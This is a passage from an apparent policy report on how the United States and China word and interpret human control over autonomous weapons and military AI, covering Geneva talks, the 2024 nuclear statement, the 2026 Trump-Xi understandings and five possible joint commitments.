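The best public evidence concerns software that helps people find targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), another CSET report, Probasco studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested an AI-supported targeting system in a series of exercises. About 20 people using the system could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

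Much of the reduction in staff could come from automating chores, such as copying coordinates between systems, so it does not show that people thought less about each target. But if 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each handles a hundred times as many. Whether they still have time to question a recommendation depends on the commander, and an exercise in which no civilians can die is a poor test of that.

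Loose language inside the Pentagon adds to the uncertainty. Horowitz recalls a senior Air Force official declaring a commitment to "meaningful human control", a phrase that US policy rejects and a stronger promise than the rules require. Horowitz also argues that the mistaken belief that US policy bans autonomous weapons slowed their development. Some American restraint before 2025 may have come from misreading the policy.

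There is also more public evidence of weak testing in the United States than in China. Most of it comes from American auditors and lawmakers, and China has no public equivalent of GAO. The higher count of documented American failures therefore mainly reflects who publishes audits, and is not good evidence that the United States tests its weapons less well.

### Reliability against speed

Both armies benefit from weapons that work and stay under control, whatever agreements they sign. A munition that hits a timber lorry instead of a launcher fails to destroy its target, and one that hits its own side kills friendly soldiers. The Chinese experts in Bresnick's study want better testing for this reason. Horowitz likewise argues that reviews can make American troops more willing to use autonomous weapons, because troops trust weapons that have passed.

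This argument is persuasive about testing but much less so about human judgment. If officers keep an operator only because the software makes mistakes, they lose that reason once the software makes fewer mistakes than the operator. The Coons-Reed exemption for unmonitored weapons follows this logic. Military self-interest also protects an army's own forces better than it protects civilians. An army that loses a truck to its own drone will find out quickly, but it may never learn that the "launcher" it hit in another strike was a farmer's trailer.

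Both militaries openly acknowledge that speed and jamming push them towards less human involvement. Horowitz considers autonomous weapons increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. China has given a similar reason for wanting autonomy.

Jamming prevents a commander from supervising or recalling a weapon after launch, but the commander can still choose the target, area and time beforehand. Speed can also reduce the time for those earlier choices, when incoming missiles are seconds away or a machine produces targets faster than officers can examine them. An army could therefore accept weapons that operate autonomously when jammed and still require careful orders, provided that it gave its officers time to write them.

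Public evidence suggests that the United States has prioritised speed since 2025. The department cut its independent testers, told its staff to accept imperfect AI and began planning a command to build drones quickly, while bills that would strengthen human judgment remained drafts. The reviews before development and fielding have remained in place. Too little evidence has been published to show which direction China is moving in. The doubts that Bresnick found date from 2022 or earlier, and many concerned technical problems that better data and models could since have reduced.

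## Whether the shared wording can support joint commitments

The United States and China have accepted the same words about human control at least four times. They joined a consensus in the GGE in 2019, 2023 and 2026, and their presidents made a bilateral statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. A joint commitment could start from any of these texts, provided that the two governments mean the same thing by it and each can tell whether the other is complying.

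### What the GGE agreed before 2026

One of the GGE's eleven guiding principles of 2019 is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that human-machine interaction, at any stage of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. How much interaction this requires depends on the operational context and on what the weapon can do. Neither China nor the United States had trouble accepting the term "human-machine interaction", because in 2018 China had promoted it and the United States had used it in the title of its working paper.

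The group went further in May 2023. It concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and that compliance requires control over these weapons, though it did not specify "human" control. It also said that states should, when necessary, train operators and limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. These measures are almost specific enough to serve as a checklist for the commander hunting a rocket launcher in the valley.

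China accepted those limits in 2023, then tried to remove two of them, area and duration, from the draft elements three years later. The words "when necessary" may explain the change. A government that thinks each army decides what is necessary gives up little by accepting the list, and has reason to object when a later draft makes the list look firmer. Still, the episode shows that states can try to reopen wording they have already agreed to in Geneva.

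The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the 2026 elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the September preparatory meeting. A government can therefore endorse the elements and still argue for something different in 2027.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

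On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as their first agreement on the point, after months in which China reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms.

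Human control was easier to agree on for nuclear weapons than for any of the systems discussed in Geneva. The nuclear case concerns only the decision to use the weapons, which belongs to the president alone in the United States and to the top leadership in China. In a war fought with drones, officers of every rank make thousands of decisions a day. The GGE also spent years discussing which systems count as autonomous. The nuclear case required no such definition, because both governments know which of their missiles carry nuclear warheads.

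The promise also required no known change in either military's practices. The Pentagon had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and the Biden administration repeated the rule in a memorandum a month before the summit. China had shown no sign of wanting software to launch its missiles, and its leaders guard their authority over the army so closely that they have little reason to delegate that decision to software. The promise would have required more of a country with a semi-automatic system for retaliating after its leaders are dead, like the one the Soviet Union built in the 1980s.

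The 2024 statement covers the decision but not the steps that lead to it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. If software had done Petrov's job and passed the warning up, a human leader would still have made the decision, but within minutes and on false information. The statement does not rule that out. The Pentagon's 2022 promise is broader because it also covers actions critical to informing the president's decision.

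#### "A prudent and responsible manner"

Biden and Xi also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The phrase matches China's 2021 position paper, in which the Foreign Ministry asks countries, especially major ones, to develop and use military AI that way. China's 2023 governance initiative contains a similar line. The phrase probably came from the Chinese side, but American officials could accept it easily because "responsible" is also their usual word for military AI. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023, which China has not joined, uses the same word.

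In the same sentence of its paper, however, China also asks countries not to seek absolute military advantage. Presenting the paper in Geneva, ambassador Li Song said that China "opposes the use of AI technologies to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. Biden and Xi left this request out of their statement, and it is hard to imagine any American administration accepting it.

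China still objects to the pursuit of absolute military advantage. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told a UN committee that the United States was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). Sun was talking about nuclear forces and missile defence, but his complaint helps explain how Chinese officials may understand "responsible". They may consider a military irresponsible if it tries to dominate its rivals, while American officials are more likely to apply the term to one that fields untested software.

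### What Trump and Xi have added

The two current governments have talked about AI more than their predecessors did. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both announced a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments differed more on human control. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

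Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The agreement would extend the 2024 promise well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent described it in two ways that differ greatly in scope.

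In the broader version, humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Read literally, this would require a person to take part each time the munition in the valley chose a launcher to attack. In the narrower version, a person only has to take part in launching any "major military operation". One strike on one launcher is hardly a major operation. Even if the strike were part of one, the general who ordered the operation would satisfy the requirement.

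Like the nuclear statement, the narrower version would not require any military to change what it does, because militaries launch major operations only when someone orders them. It is also compatible with both governments' policies, since Directive 3000.09 lets one order cover several attacks and China's 2022 paper describes weapons carrying out missions that people assign. The broader version would be a real change for both governments.

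The term "super intelligence" adds another difficulty. CBS News reports that the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but none of the weapons policies uses it. A loitering munition that finds radars by their signals may run on decades-old fixed rules. The directive still counts it as an autonomous weapon, but few engineers would call its software intelligent, let alone super-intelligent.

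All this comes from the American side. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work, and no matching Chinese text had appeared by early December. The two governments' accounts of a summit can differ, as they did after their leaders met in Beijing in May. The White House wrote mainly about economic ties, while the Chinese account put a broader strategic understanding first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

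Neither government has publicly withdrawn the 2024 statement. Using a nuclear weapon would be a major military operation, so Bessent's account, if accurate, implicitly reaffirms that statement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish one sentence in both languages to settle which version they meant.

### Votes in New York and a mandate in Geneva

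The two governments have moved in different directions on treaties. In 2023 the United States voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In November 2025 an Assembly committee approved another by 156 votes to 5, with the United States against and China abstaining again. The United States voted against again in October 2026, on a text urging the CCW to move to negotiations. Reports of that vote did not list China among the five opponents, so it may have abstained or voted in favour.

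Washington gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November 2026, quoted at length in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that states could adopt voluntary rules faster and update them more easily as technology changes, and that such rules would avoid a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify a treaty. Washington also argued that no one has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

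If China ratified a protocol and the United States did not, the two countries would be under separate legal regimes, and the same swarm could be unlawful for one side of a war and lawful for the other. Voluntary rules have a similar problem, because each government decides for itself how far to follow them. A treaty would at least make clear which commitments each government had made.

China's position is less clear. In an October 2025 speech at the United Nations, published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but did not explain what would make them mature. A month later, China (2025) submitted a working paper that called the CCW "a crucial platform" for agreeing on possible recommendations, which is a modest goal.

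At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, China's delegate asked for a mandate reached through "consensus-based negotiations" and did not mention a protocol, a deadline or legal force. That was China's position before the conference. The conference decides by consensus, so China at least did not object to the outcome.

That outcome gave neither side in Geneva what it wanted. The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding result, but got two years with the legal form undecided. States that wanted a treaty did not get a mandate to negotiate one. Jurist reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The GGE is also supposed to recommend whether the result should be binding, but it decides by consensus, so any government can block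 the recommendation.

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Their opposition may have suited Beijing, because as long as others block a treaty, China can support one in principle without revealing what it would sign. According to Fudan University, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described the military use of AI in June as "an irreversible trend", so China is unlikely to want a treaty that would stop its own forces from adopting AI.

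### Five possible commitments

The two governments could still make smaller promises to each other, either inside the CCW or between themselves. The table tests five of them.

| Commitment | Have both accepted the words? | Do they mean the same? | Could outsiders see compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Yes, in 2024 | Yes for the decision itself; unclear for warning and advice | No |
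| People can deactivate a weapon in time | Only with qualifications | No | Partly, in a demonstration |
| A system may not change its own mission | In the 2026 elements, after both had objected | Partly: both want prior authorisation to count | Rarely |
| People remain responsible | Yes, since 2019 | Broadly, but not on which person | Partly, after an incident |
| The two militaries exchange testing practice | Partly, for legal reviews | Largely | Yes, though not whether the information is honest |

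A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the software that connects it to a command post. If either government broke its promise to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the other might learn of it only in a crisis. This matters less than it would for most arms control, because a leader who cheated would gain little and would give up their own control over the decision. Leaders would have more reason to cheat on early warning, where software could save minutes, so a promise that covered warning would be more valuable but harder to trust.

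Even timely deactivation, which looks like the easiest promise to check, would be hard to verify. Engineers could launch a munition, jam its link and let visitors watch what it does. But if the munition breaks off its attack, the test also shows a rival that jamming can stop it. The army may also use a different version in war, since changing the behaviour might take only a software update. The two governments do not agree on the substance either, since each proposed its own heavily qualified wording in September 2026.

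A promise limited to peacetime might work better. The two defence ministries have had voluntary rules for encounters between their ships since 2014, and extended them to aircraft in 2015. They could add a rule that an armed drone boat near the other side's ships must always have an operator who can stop it. A captain who hailed the boat by radio and got an answer would have some evidence of compliance. Neither military would have to reveal how its weapons behave when jammed in wartime.

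In Geneva, the United States and China both resisted the proposed measure on changes of mission, China partly because it worried that the measure would exclude authorisation given in advance. Both could probably accept a narrower rule, under which a weapon may not attack a type of target, or enter an area, that no person has authorised. Under this rule, a munition sent to destroy launchers could attack a command truck if the order listed command trucks as a second choice, but not because its software had learned that trucks were more valuable. China has an additional reason to accept the rule, since it regards as dangerous any weapon that expands its own functions beyond human expectations.

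Nobody could tell from the wreck of the truck whether the attack had followed such a rule. The software might have changed the mission, it might have mistaken the truck for a launcher, or the order might have allowed the attack. Investigators would need the weapon's records and the written order to tell which had happened, and no army would give those to its main rival.

Human responsibility has the firmest shared wording of the five, with a "must" that both governments accepted in 2019. The wording demands little of either government, because each chooses whom to hold responsible. Even so, it could be useful between two navies that operate close together. In December 2016 a Chinese crew took an unarmed American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. If an armed drone fired on a patrol boat, a government that had promised to take responsibility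 for its machines could not simply blame the software.

The two governments could use the incident channel announced in September to each name an office responsible for answering calls about uncrewed weapons at any hour. Each side would quickly learn whether the other's office answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

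An exchange of testing practices would depend least on resolving the disagreement over "judgment" and "control". The GGE agreed in 2019 that voluntary exchanges of good practice on legal reviews could be beneficial, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets, and including testing would be a small extension. The two militaries could discuss test methods without revealing any results. For example, if testers see no mistakes in a series of independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. To show at that confidence level that a munition mistakes fewer than one timber lorry in 200 for a launcher, they would need to test it on about 600 lorries with no mistakes. Each side would benefit from knowing that the other uses such a standard, even without seeing its data.

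There are two serious objections to exchanging information on testing. Better testing produces better weapons, so each side would help its rival to some degree. Also, a 1999 US law bars the Pentagon from exchanges that would endanger national security by exposing China's military to certain advanced capabilities, which would exclude many of the details engineers care about. China would also find it harder to begin, because it has published so little about testing autonomous weapons that almost anything it told the Americans would be new, while the Americans could start with a directive that is already public.

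### A floor or a false comfort

Diplomats who defend loose wording argue that it gives later talks a starting point. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE, told the preparatory meeting that working on one shared text had moved delegations "from political positioning to legal, military and technological consideration". The record gives this some support, because governments that would not have accepted the 2026 text in 2019 reached it by stages. The 2019 principles did not describe an autonomous weapon or specify any limit on its use. By 2023 the group had a list of limits, and by 2026 it also had a description of the weapon.

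Shared wording also gives critics something to quote. If a Chinese official defended a weapon for which no human was accountable, an American diplomat could quote the principle that China accepted in 2019, and a Chinese diplomat could do the same if an American official defended one. But this works only against conduct that clearly contradicts the wording. China's attempt to delete the limits on area and duration shows how easily a government can back away from a commitment when an earlier text included the words "when necessary".

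Critics can point to an earlier Chinese promise to the United States. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House, alongside President Obama, that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. American officials took this as a commitment. China later put missiles on the islands, but called them necessary defences and did not consider this militarisation. Because "militarise" was vague, the two sides had only postponed their disagreement, and the Americans felt cheated when it resurfaced.

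Austria's delegate, speaking about autonomous weapons in September, similarly warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. The danger would be more immediate between two navies. An American captain might hear that Chinese drone boats are "under human control", assume that a person approves each shot, and sail close to one, expecting somebody in a control room to see that the ship is harmless. But "control" may mean only that headquarters can halt the boat, and there may be nobody watching the screen. A Chinese captain could make the same mistake about American "human judgment", when the last such judgment may have been an order given the day before.

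Vague wording is therefore more useful in a negotiation than at sea. In Geneva, nobody acts on the phrase "control and human judgment" alone, and drafters have two years to make it more precise. Such a phrase becomes dangerous when a government presents it as a safeguard and its own officers believe it. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding is more worrying than the 2026 elements because it sounds like a rule already in force but isn't based on an agreed text. The 2024 nuclear statement is safer to rely on, mostly because neither leader wants to break it.

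### Expert talks and shared definitions

Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have tried to find hidden disagreements before officials encounter them. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS began theirs in 2019. Two of the best-known participants, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, wrote about the talks together in 2020. Such participants know what their governments think but cannot make commitments for them, so they can admit that a phrase is unclear without causing a diplomatic incident.

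The parallel glossaries that these talks produced in 2024 are their most practical result for joint commitments. For example, an American negotiator who had read the Tsinghua scholars' strict definition of "meaningful human control" would not assume that Chinese officials avoid the phrase because they oppose human control.

Two separate glossaries are not a shared definition, and neither government has adopted its own side's list. Definitions also leave many questions unsettled. For example, both sides could agree that control includes the ability to suspend a weapon but disagree about whether a munition may keep searching for targets after it loses its communications link.

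The experts could get further if each group took the same twenty hypothetical attacks, including the munition with the lost link, and separately wrote down whether its own country's policy allows each one and which person made the decision. Officials could safely use a common phrase for attacks on which the answers matched. If the answers differed, the two governments would have to add a sentence to the phrase or leave that kind of attack out of any joint commitment.

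The two governments' first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint text. In the new Super Intelligence Dialogue, they could ask both militaries to answer such a list of cases, although some answers would reveal how their weapons behave in combat. The easiest cases to start with would be peacetime ones, such as an armed drone boat that loses contact with its operator 500 metres from the other side's ship.
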